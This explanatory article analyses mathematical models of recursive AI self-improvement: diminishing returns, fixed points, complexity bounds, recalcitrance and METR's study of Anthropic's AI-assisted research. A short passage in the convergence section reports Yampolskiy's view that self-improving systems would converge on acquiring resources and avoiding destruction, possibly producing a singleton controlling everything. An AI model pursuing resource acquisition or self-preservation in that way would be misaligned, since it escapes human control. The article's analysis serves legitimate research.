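# Diminishing returns and convergence in recursive self-improvement

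## How self-improvement is modelled, and the shapes its curve can take

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, with or without human involvement. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about where this process leads. If each system is better than the last at designing its successor, progress might keep accelerating. But improvements may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and progress could then become very slow or stop at some level. Much of the argument is about which simple mathematical model fits the process.

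The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found the same mechanism in a piece Good wrote in 1959.

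The philosopher David Chalmers later examined the argument's assumptions in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version, a first system more intelligent than its human creators builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on, with each more intelligent than its creator by at least some fixed amount. After enough steps, the result is superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if intelligence does not correlate with design ability.

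The self-improvement loop exists in late 2026, but people still do much of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of that work counted as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an eleven-week study of the company. METR attributed perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*), but called that share uncertain. It did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants.

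Writers define recursive self-improvement differently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the phrase for a system that designs its successor with no human help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. The wider sense is more useful here because it leaves open how the process ends.

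### What a model keeps track of

A model of the self-improvement loop represents how capable the system is at a given time with a number, the capability level A. A might stand for intelligence, or for something easier to define, such as how efficiently the system uses computing power. In these models, a state variable is any quantity whose current value determines the next improvement. The simplest models have only one, A, so the rest of the curve can be calculated from its current value. Richer models have more state variables. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) adds four resources (compute, data, energy and capital) and lets policy decisions influence all five variables.

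An improvement cycle is one pass through the loop, from a system to its improved successor. The generation time is how long a cycle takes, a term Ord borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Models come in two basic forms. The step form is

A(n+1) = F(A(n))

where n counts cycles. Put the present level into the rule F and out comes the next level. It often helps to write F as the old level plus a gain, A(n) + f(A(n)), since most of the dispute is about what happens to the gain.

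The continuous form is

dA/dt = f(A)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. In the step form f is an amount added per cycle, whereas here it is an amount added per unit of time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* obtains the continuous form from the step form by letting the time between updates shrink towards zero.

Whether the continuous form is a fair approximation depends on how long the steps are. Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve is close enough for most purposes. Many cycles of AI development last months or years, and the difference can then be large, even when the growth rule looks the same. Growth of 50% per cycle multiplies the level by about 58 over ten cycles. The equation dA/dt = 0.5A, run for ten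 units of time, multiplies it by about 148, because each gain starts to produce further gains immediately rather than at the end of the cycle.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

An obvious objection to Good's argument is that the easy improvements come first. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that sequence continued forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began.

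In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth would follow. Diminishing returns were one of his six reasons. He argued that most AI systems so far had made the easy gains first and then run into great difficulty. A system might also improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below some bound. For example, if each generation improves by half as much as the last, Walsh wrote, the system will "never get beyond doubling its overall intelligence".

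The ceiling is a doubling only if the first gain is half the starting level, a condition he left out. Gains that keep halving add up to twice the first gain, so a system whose first cycle doubled it would approach three times its starting level. The broader point, that endless improvement can have a ceiling, still holds.

Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, replied the following year in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), pointing to the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Each term is smaller than the one before, but the sum eventually exceeds any given number, so diminishing gains do not imply a limit.

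The four systems in the table below start at a capability level of 1. The first row follows Walsh's halving rule and the second follows Yampolskiy's series.

| Gain in each cycle | After 1 cycle | After 2 | After 10 | After 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then half the previous gain each time | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.999 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1/n in cycle n | 2 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 15.4 | none |
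| 0.5 every time | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 500,001 | none |
| 50% of the present level | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 | a number with 176,092 digits | none |

Yampolskiy's series starts with a larger gain, 1 instead of 0.5, but that does not explain the result. Halving all its gains makes the first one 0.5 as well, and the level still passes 2 on the fourth cycle.

Yampolskiy is right about the logic, but growth without a limit can still be very slow. In his example, the system grows about fifteenfold in a million cycles and would need more than 10^42 cycles to reach a level of 100, so the example supports an intelligence explosion less than it seems to.

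The top two rows differ in how fast the gains shrink, and a small difference can decide whether there is a ceiling. Ord shows that gains of 1/n add up without limit, as do the slightly smaller gains of 1/(n log n), while gains of 1/n raised to any power above 1 have a finite sum. With gains of 1/n^1.01, a system stands at 3.90 after ten cycles, against 3.93 for the harmonic rule, 1/n. The harmonic system grows without limit, while the other never passes about 101.6. Nobody could tell the two apart from ten cycles of noisy, real measurements. Even careful observation of diminishing returns is therefore weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

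Yampolskiy also replied that a system's discoveries about how to improve might become more valuable as the system improves. He thought it "just as possible" that returns would not diminish, but gave no evidence that the two outcomes were equally likely. Walsh's evidence was also thin, a general impression of how AI systems had performed up to 2016. He also cited the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that deeper understanding of a natural system demands ever more specialised knowledge. This is a reason for gains to shrink, but it doesn't establish how quickly they shrink, and the answer depends on that rate.

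### The level and the rate

Walsh and Yampolskiy disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. In his reply, Yampolskiy compared Walsh's argument with a passage from his own 2015 paper, which also predicted that easy improvements would give way to rarer and smaller ones, "producing a Bell curve of valuable changes".

Yampolskiy's bell curve shows how much the system improves in each period. When this rate falls, capability keeps rising, but more slowly. Capability over time therefore follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top, which means Yampolskiy was describing a plateau in capability rather than a decline.

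The rules in the table look quite different when plotted as rates. The rate falls towards zero under both the halving rule and the 1/n rule, although only the halving rule has a ceiling. A constant gain gives a flat line, and 50% growth gives a rate that climbs with the level. Returns that are steady in absolute terms can still diminish in percentage terms. The system that gains 0.5 every cycle grows by 50% in its first cycle and by about 9% in its tenth.

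METR's study is a real example of the same distinction. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) added METR's caution that the index is built on tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Even if the figure is exactly right, it shows only that scores began rising faster. They could continue rising at the new rate, and an explosion would need that rate to keep increasing.

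Rapid growth alone does not show that AI self-improvement is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how feedback from better AI speeds up research while further advances become harder to make. In that model, rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-sustaining feedback. For instance, a lab could progress quickly because it is spending heavily, even if AI contributes little. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which rules out one explanation of that kind.

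### Cycles and calendar years

The table is in cycles, but people planning around AI want to know about years. The generation time converts cycles into years, and it can completely change the shape of the curve.

The system that grows by 50% per cycle might take one year to complete its first cycle, with each later cycle taking 50% longer than the one before, perhaps because experiments keep getting bigger. The tenth cycle would then end after about 113 years. The system's level would still grow exponentially with the number of cycles, but it would grow linearly with time, by half a unit a year.

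Progress accelerates when each improvement cycle is shorter than the last. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the same chips that they improve. They take two years to double computing speed, and then they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur within that time in this model. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since faster machines need not be cleverer. The two explosions can also combine. If each machine is twice as fast as its predecessor and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the same four years.

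Ord draws the stronger conclusion from this arithmetic that if the generation time shrinks quickly enough, growth under even the 1/n rule passes every finite level before a fixed date, which he calls singular growth. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, singular growth is impossible under any rule with finite gains, however fast the gains increase. He thinks a minimum is very likely. The loops that might feed self-improvement take decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for better ways of training a model from scratch, and seconds for changes to the software around a finished model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so he expects their gains to run out early unless the slower loops keep making progress.

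Ord still thinks a modest loop could be harmful. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### The positions in the dispute

In the fixed-point view, self-improvement settles at a capability level that further cycles don't change, as the halving rule settles at 2. Others hold that returns are logarithmic, so progress never stops, but each equal gain requires multiplying the total effort by the same factor. A third group expects the rate of improvement to rise, peak and fade, so that capability follows an S-curve. Others disagree with all three views and argue that feedback from more capable AI can outpace the growing difficulty of research, at least for a time. Some writers offer process-based accounts, which describe the stages of the loop and its obstacles without specifying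 a state variable.

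## The view that self-improvement settles at a fixed point

The simplest argument for a fixed point needs just two assumptions, that there is a highest possible capability level and that a lab replaces each system only with a better one. Capability then never falls, and the total gains cannot exceed the distance between the starting level and the maximum, so capability must settle at some level. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that repeatedly revise computer code. If code quality has a fixed maximum and every round of revision improves it, the gains must shrink towards zero.

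A maximum probably exists, since the matter and energy available for computing are finite. The other assumption is harder to meet than it looks. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy pointed out that changes to a general-purpose system involve trade-offs. If one version is better at chess and another is better at poker, someone has to decide which is more capable. He added that nobody knows how a system could test for intelligence above its own level.

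A compiler that makes other programs run faster is a small example of a system that stops improving when it is applied to its own code. Yampolskiy (2015) imagined this case in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. As an illustration, he suggested that the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. If the gains kept shrinking in the same proportion, the compiler would end up about 24% faster than it began. It probably stops improving because the faster version still performs the same optimisations, so it is no better at finding improvements.

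Yampolskiy used the compiler as an example of ordinary self-improvement. He reserved the word "recursive" for systems that also get better at improving themselves, and thought such systems might escape diminishing returns. The compiler therefore supports the fixed-point view only if AI development, like the compiler, does not get better at improving itself.

### Stable fixed points

A fixed point is a capability level A* that the improvement rule F leaves unchanged:

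A* = F(A*)

A system at this level can go through another cycle, but its successor will be no more capable. For example, take the rule

F(A) = A + 0.3(10 − A)

Each cycle closes 30% of the gap between the present level and 10. A system that starts at 1 rises to 3.7, then 5.59, then 6.91, and reaches about 9.75 after ten cycles. A system that starts at 14 falls to 12.8, then 11.96, and reaches about 10.11 after ten cycles. Both approach 10, which is the fixed point. Walsh's halving rule works the same way but closes half the gap to 2.

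Behavior near a fixed point depends on the slope of F there, which is how much F(A) changes per small change in A. Each cycle multiplies a small gap between the level and the fixed point by approximately this slope. In the example the slope is 0.7, so about 70% of the gap remains after each cycle. If the slope is between −1 and 1, small gaps shrink and the fixed point is stable. If it is between −1 and 0, the level also overshoots, landing on alternate sides of the fixed point as it closes in. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, small gaps grow and the fixed point is unstable. At exactly 1 or −1, the slope alone does not determine whether the fixed point is stable.

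This condition only covers systems that are already close to the fixed point. The contraction-mapping theorem, which Stefan Banach stated in 1922, covers systems that start far away. If every cycle shrinks the gap between any two capability levels by at least some fixed percentage, there is exactly one fixed point, and systems approach it from every starting level. There cannot be two fixed points, because systems at each of them would stay there instead of moving closer together. In the example, the systems that start at 1 and 14 are 13 apart at first and 0.37 apart after ten cycles.

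The fixed percentage is essential. Under the rule F(A) = A + 1/A, any two systems that start at 1 or above also move closer together each cycle, and their gains shrink. But the gain never reaches zero, so the rule has no fixed point. A system that starts at 1 reaches about 141 after 10,000 cycles and keeps rising without limit. Therefore, neither a narrowing gap between systems nor diminishing returns is enough to establish a ceiling.

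The system that starts at 14 is also strange, because each cycle makes it worse. A lab that noticed this would keep the old system, which would stay at 14. Every level from 10 upwards would then be a fixed point, and a system's final level could depend on where it started. Convergence from above requires damage that nobody detects or can prevent. Yampolskiy suggested one possibility, that small errors might accumulate over many generations until the software malfunctions or evaluates its successors incorrectly.

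### Unstable fixed points and the introspection threshold

An unstable fixed point acts as a threshold. Reversing the sign of the gap in the earlier rule, and moving the fixed point to 2, gives

F(A) = A + 0.3(A − 2)

The slope is now 1.3. A system that starts at 2.1 moves away from the fixed point, slowly at first, and reaches about 21 after twenty cycles. A system that starts at 1.9 gets worse each time and hits zero in the twelfth cycle. The fixed point at 2 is therefore a threshold for takeoff. A more complicated rule could have both a threshold and a ceiling, with an unstable fixed point at 2 and a stable one at 10.

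John von Neumann proposed a threshold of this kind for machines that build other machines. Below a critical size, he thought, each machine could only build something simpler than itself, but above that size the process could become "explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that AI has an equivalent threshold. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and target modifications. They claim informally that below a critical level of this capacity, errors accumulate and performance stalls or declines, while at or above it each cycle brings a real gain.

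Their informal claim describes something like an unstable fixed point, but their formal conjecture is weaker. They have no single number for the complexity of a language model, so they cannot plot F or calculate its slope. Instead, they define the threshold by whether a system can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is trying to improve. They conjecture that sustained self-modification requires this ability, but add that having it does not guarantee better performance. In the example above, by contrast, every system that starts just above 2 grows.

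The fixed point in the paper is a program, not a capability level. It comes from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which states that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves the same before and after the transformation. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to show that a program can, in principle, simulate its own code for a limited number of steps. The proof does not show how much a system would gain from doing so.

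Zhang and colleagues describe current language models as "quasi-introspective". The models have some ability to predict their own limits, but they are unreliable at detecting their own errors, and there is no established evidence that they can inspect and control their own weights. The paper connects these limitations to the tendency of self-improvement loops to level off after a few rounds. But levelling off is poor evidence for a threshold higher up, because a system below an unstable fixed point should get worse. A system that levels off looks more like one approaching a stable fixed point.

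### Convergence to a level and convergence to a design

Systems can converge to the same capability level without becoming similar in other ways. For example, two equally strong chess programs can have quite different code. Yampolskiy made a more ambitious claim in his RSI (recursive self-improvement) Convergence Theory, which holds that all systems that pursue superintelligence end up with the same software architecture, whatever the details of the first system. He expected that architecture to be a computable approximation of AIXI.

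AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It assigns a probability to every computable environment it might be in, giving higher probabilities to environments that shorter programs can describe. It updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so Yampolskiy's theory requires an approximation.

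Yampolskiy argued that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will eventually reach it, probably by different routes. He expected them to then try to run faster by making their code smaller, until they all discover the smallest program with that level of ability. He noted that this convergence could fail if intelligence has no upper limit, if many equally short programs have the maximum ability, or if the systems are specialists, each optimised for a different environment.

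He called the theory an intuition from a thought experiment, and its second step is doubtful because a smaller program is not necessarily faster. Chess programs, for example, often store the correct moves for endings with only a few pieces. The stored moves take up far more space, but looking up a move is much faster than working it out. Systems optimized for speed might therefore become larger, and they might store different things.

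AIXI is also less of a single endpoint than the theory requires. Which environments count as simple depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this choice can completely change how AIXI behaves. For any computable way of acting, however foolish, some choice of machine makes AIXI keep acting that way unless it expects a reward close to zero, because it assigns a high probability to receiving nothing forever if it does anything else. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory". Two systems that both approximate it closely could therefore behave completely differently.

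*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method can reduce the problem, since an agent that tries other actions can discover that its initial beliefs were wrong. Exploration might make different agents' behaviour more alike over time, but it would not give them the same code.

Yampolskiy also expected goals to converge, since acquiring resources and avoiding destruction are useful for many purposes. He thought this could produce a singleton, a single decision-making agent in control of everything. But systems that share the goal of acquiring resources can compete for them. AIXI's reward comes from outside, so even two identical copies could pursue different goals. Yampolskiy also thought that the space of possible minds probably has stable attractors both below and above human intelligence, in which case where a system settles may depend on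 where it starts.

### What could set the ceiling

Convergence to a level requires weaker assumptions than convergence to a design, but something must still stop the improvement. Ord lists six possible ceilings. The table gives his reasons for each and adds what would have to change for it to rise.

| Ceiling | Why improvement might stop there | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must run experiments to gain knowledge and may be unable to predict chaotic systems | Nothing |
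| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it is slow | Expansion into the galaxy |
| Hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing | A different kind of hardware |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power | A different kind of algorithm |
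| Training data | Existing data lacks a lot of information, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words | New data |
| The starting AI | Limitations of the first system may stall the process early | A different starting system |

Self-improvement stops at the lowest ceiling it cannot raise. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, and different explosions might end at different levels.

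The physical limits are the most certain, but also the furthest away. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thought that physics would probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he also thought computers were so far from the limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would still transform the world, which he considered a reasonable approximation to a true singularity.

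Some physical limits restrict how fast a system can improve rather than how capable it can become. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, as part of its bound on how fast capability can grow. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3 × 10^29 bits per second. A cap on speed can rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but it does not create a fixed point, because a system could keep improving at the maximum speed forever.

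Limits inherited from the starting system could apply much sooner. As a system becomes more complex, understanding it may require exponentially more intelligence, a problem Yampolskiy called the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp. A system that can at first fully analyse its own workings could lose that ability as it improves, and its self-improvement would then stall.

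He also sketched a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. If this were right, every system would already be at a fixed point. But the argument treats anything a system could eventually do as something it can do now. By the same reasoning, a student who can learn calculus already knows it. A model of self-improvement has to distinguish what a system can do at each stage, and the proof does not.

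### A distant ceiling and a changing rule

Even if a ceiling certainly exists, it may have little influence on the next few decades. Ord illustrates how a ceiling slows growth with the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

In the continuous form, a fixed point is a level where dA/dt is zero, which here is K. The second term slows growth very little when A is far below K. If k is 0.5, K is one million and a system starts at 1, it reaches about 21,550 after 20 units of time, only 2% less than the 22,030 it would have reached without a ceiling. Knowing that this system will converge therefore tells us almost nothing about its early growth, which is the period that matters most.

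The fixed-point view is much more informative if the ceiling is close. But the contraction-mapping theorem assumes a fixed rule F, and self-improvement may change the rule. Suppose a system closes 30% of the gap to its ceiling each cycle, but the ceiling of 10 rises by 1 every time, perhaps because the system helps invent better algorithms. The level eventually stays about 3.3 below the ceiling and gains 1 per cycle. If the ceiling instead rises by 10% per cycle, the level eventually also grows by 10% per cycle, at three-quarters of the ceiling's height. In both cases each cycle's rule, taken by itself, has a slope of 0.7 and a single stable fixed point, but the system never settles because that point rises every cycle.

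Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make this objection precise for coding agents. On their criterion, an agent's gains must shrink towards zero unless the set of changes available to it expands. They suggest that this set can expand without any change to the underlying model, when an agent rewrites its scaffold, the tools, tests and prompts around the model. For instance, an agent might write a script that tests parts of a program separately, then use it in later rounds to check repairs it previously couldn't check.

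Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proved that picking the best answer from several agents reaches the ceiling of the best single agent sooner but does not raise it. They also assume that a frozen model has an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold can exceed, so going further would require changing the model itself.

They have not tested their scaffold hypothesis, but they propose an experiment that would hold a model fixed, add capabilities to its scaffold one at a time and measure how the gains change. A growing set of possible changes also does not guarantee sustained progress, since the new changes might be worth less and less.

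Supporters of convergence can reply that a changing rule is a sign of an incomplete model, and that a moving ceiling should be treated as another state variable. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* takes this approach, giving its four resources their own rule of change alongside the rule for capability. The combined rule can stay fixed while the apparent ceiling on capability rises, and the contraction-mapping theorem can apply to the whole system.

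This reply fixes the mathematics but makes the theorem's condition harder to satisfy. The combined rule has to bring different starting points closer together in resources as well as in capability. It fails if a small lead in capability attracts more investment, which buys more compute and widens the lead. The limit on research can also move when scientists make a major advance, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows.

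Convergence is easier to defend for a system that receives nothing from outside. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a formal result that a system that only revises itself can never make a qualitative jump in computing ability. Another result, by Zenil, is that language models that train themselves cannot improve without limit unless they keep receiving useful information from outside or acquire a way to build symbolic models. Both results depend on their modelling assumptions, and neither describes an AI company very well, because companies keep adding chips, data and the ideas of human researchers. The models they build are therefore not yet bound by the limits on what a model can do alone.

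## The view that returns are logarithmic

Under the harmonic rule, the nth cycle adds 1/n to capability, so the total gain after n cycles is about the natural logarithm of n. Each further unit of capability therefore requires about 2.7 times as many cycles in total.

Three arguments connect self-improvement with a logarithm. They concern the complexity of programs, the growing difficulty of improvement, and the returns an AI gets from applying its thinking to improving itself. They rest on different assumptions, so a reply to one often does not address the others.

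### The complexity of a closed sequence

The algorithmic complexity of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

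Matt Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked the members of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, for a working model of recursive self-improvement. His rules excluded any outside advice on how to improve and random changes followed by outside selection. He listed arguments on both sides. One argument against self-improvement was that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.

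That claim is slightly too strong, as Peter de Blanc pointed out a week later. His counterexample is a machine that builds copies of itself, each storing in memory a model number one higher than its parent's. Its descendants are endless and all different. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the original, so some descendant must be more complex. The first one to exceed the original's complexity had a parent that did not, so that parent built a machine more complex than itself.

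Mahoney's later result allows for this small growth. In September 2008 Mahoney announced a draft paper with a formal definition, which Yampolskiy summarises. A program is recursively self-improving if it outputs a successor, the successor outputs another, and so on forever, with each better than the last at achieving a fixed numerical goal. The complexity of the nth program in this sequence then grows no faster than log n. The bound follows in four steps:

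1. Take the shortest program that produces the first system, P1. Its length is the complexity of P1.
2. Add a loop that runs P1 to get P2, runs P2 to get P3, and so on. These instructions have the same length however many times the loop repeats.
3. Add the number n, which sets where the loop stops. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.
4. The combined program prints Pn. The complexity of Pn is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it cannot exceed the length of this one.

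In symbols, with K for complexity:

K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + log₂ n + a small overhead

A billion cycles therefore add only about 30 bits, roughly the size of a four-letter word in a text file. Yampolskiy took the bound to mean that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice. For comparison, Mahoney estimated that a human brain can learn about 10^9 bits, although the genes that build it contain only 10^7.

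### Complexity and capability

The bound is correct, but it limits capability only if more capable systems must be more complex. De Blanc's machine shows that complexity can grow without any gain in capability. Most numbers near a billion take about 30 bits to write, so the machine's descendants become about as complex as the bound allows, even though only their model numbers have changed.

In reply to de Blanc, Thomas McCabe (2008) countered that a billion PCs can do far more than one, even though their complexity is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's.

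The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this reply in *Complexity and Intelligence*. Random noise has the highest complexity for its length, but adding noise to a system does not make it better at mathematics. Conversely, he suggested that the true laws of physics might take only about 500 bits to write down. With unlimited memory and time, a program of that length could simulate a universe, including every civilisation in it and all their discoveries. By this measure, the civilisations would be no more complex than the program.

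Yudkowsky's example needs an impractical amount of computing, but DeepMind's AlphaZero is a less extreme case. In 2017 it went from random play to beating a leading chess program by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. If its random numbers came from an ordinary software generator, someone could in principle recreate the trained system from the training code, the generator's starting value and the number of training steps, so the trained system would be barely more complex than the untrained one. AlphaZero shows that a nearly closed system can gain a lot of ability, although its learning method stayed the same throughout, so it did not get better at improving itself.

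A Twitter user later revived the complexity argument, defining intelligence as accurate prediction and assuming that better predictors must be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong forum post, rejects this assumption. A short program can specify an ideal reasoner's initial probabilities and its rule for updating them. A worse reasoner can be much more complex, because a complete description of it must include its particular mistakes.

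One commenter compared two ways to predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. The parabola needs fewer numbers and gives better predictions.

Algorithmic complexity also ignores running time. Denis (2008), another member of SL4, described self-improvement as finding ways to solve the same problems with less time and memory. For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time, or it can multiply a billion by a billion and one and halve the result. The second method is much faster and no more complex. A system could make many such improvements without coming near Mahoney's bound.

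In the same exchange, Mahoney conceded that his definitions could not distinguish recursive self-improvement from any program whose output would improve if it ran longer. He asked how to define the idea more meaningfully.

A system's complexity does limit which sequences it can be guaranteed to learn to predict. In another message Mahoney cited Shane Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which showed that a predictor guaranteed to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. A closed system therefore cannot extend this guarantee very far, however many cycles of self-improvement it goes through. But the guarantee has to cover sequences designed to defeat a particular predictor, and a system can be useful without handling those.

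The bound also stops applying once information enters from outside, and McCabe noted that any real device receives very complex input. A system needs outside information to learn facts it cannot deduce, such as the result of a coin toss or the population of a city. Yudkowsky thought outside information mattered much less for mathematics, since a system with unlimited memory could work through every observation it might make and its own reaction to each.

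Mahoney deliberately excluded outside information, so he counted books on how to write books as possible self-improvement, but not machine learning, education or evolution. His result, like the others on closed systems, is therefore a poor guide to AI companies. Whether those companies face diminishing returns depends on how hard the next improvement is to find.

### Rising resistance to improvement

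The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple equation for the speed of self-improvement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote it as:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, which plays the same role as A. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to being improved. Benthall pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, so the equation is more useful for clarifying intuitions than for making forecasts.

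Benthall assumed that part of the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and that the rest comes at a fixed rate from outside, such as from a team of researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, because a more intelligent system puts in more effort and each unit of effort brings the same return. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty eventually cancel out, and intelligence grows at a steady rate.

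He concluded that in the second case there would be no intelligence explosion and much less risk of catastrophe. This conclusion depends partly on the steady rate of growth, which the equation does not specify. Linear growth could still transform the world if each year's gain were large.

Neither of Benthall's cases is logarithmic. Logarithmic growth requires resistance to rise much faster, so that the rate of improvement falls by the same percentage with each unit of capability gained:

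dA/dt = k e^(−cA)

Bostrom's equation takes this form if effort is constant and recalcitrance grows exponentially with capability. The constant k is the rate of improvement when A is zero, and c determines how quickly further improvement gets harder. Multiplying both sides by e^(cA) gives

e^(cA) dA/dt = k

The left side is the rate at which e^(cA)/c changes. Therefore e^(cA) rises by ck in every unit of time. If the system starts at A₀, then

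e^(cA) = e^(cA₀) + ckt

and taking logarithms gives

A(t) = (1/c) ln(e^(cA₀) + ckt)

Each unit of capability takes e^c times as long as the one before. If c is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, each unit takes twice as long.

The table compares this curve with three others, two of which Benthall did not consider. In the slower of these two, the rate of improvement halves with each unit gained. In the other, which comes from the SL4 message *simplistic models of capability growth*, the rate is inversely proportional to capability. All four systems start at a level of 1 and initially improve at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

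| Rate of improvement | Shape of the curve | Level after 10 units of time | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to A | Exponential | 22,026 | a number with 435 digits | a number with 434,295 digits |
| Constant | Linear | 11 | 1,001 | 1,000,001 |
| Proportional to 1/A | Square root | 4.6 | 44.7 | 1,414 |
| Halves with each unit of A | Logarithmic | 4.0 | 10.4 | 20.4 |

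The logarithmic row assumes constant effort, so it leaves out the feedback in recursive self-improvement. Adding feedback by making effort rise in proportion to A changes the result little, because resistance still doubles with each unit of A. After a million units of time, the system reaches about 25 instead of about 20.

Logarithmic returns are compatible with decades of steady progress if effort grows exponentially. For example, if each further unit of capability requires doubling the total effort spent so far, and total effort doubles every year, capability rises by one unit a year. Progress slows sharply when effort stops growing so fast.

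The main question is how quickly resistance rises. Like Walsh, Benthall expected the easy improvements to come first, but growth could still be linear, logarithmic or something in between.

He tried to be more specific by examining prediction, a skill that is useful for almost any goal. He considered a system that starts with some initial probabilities and updates them as data arrives. It can improve its predictions in four ways:

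- It can calculate the updates more accurately, but perfect accuracy is the limit.
- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can change its initial probabilities, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose better ones.
- It can collect better data, which has no known limit but depends on the system's environment.

Benthall concluded that a system could not sustain an intelligence explosion by changing its algorithms alone. It would also need better hardware and data, and its growth would slow if these became harder to obtain as it improved.

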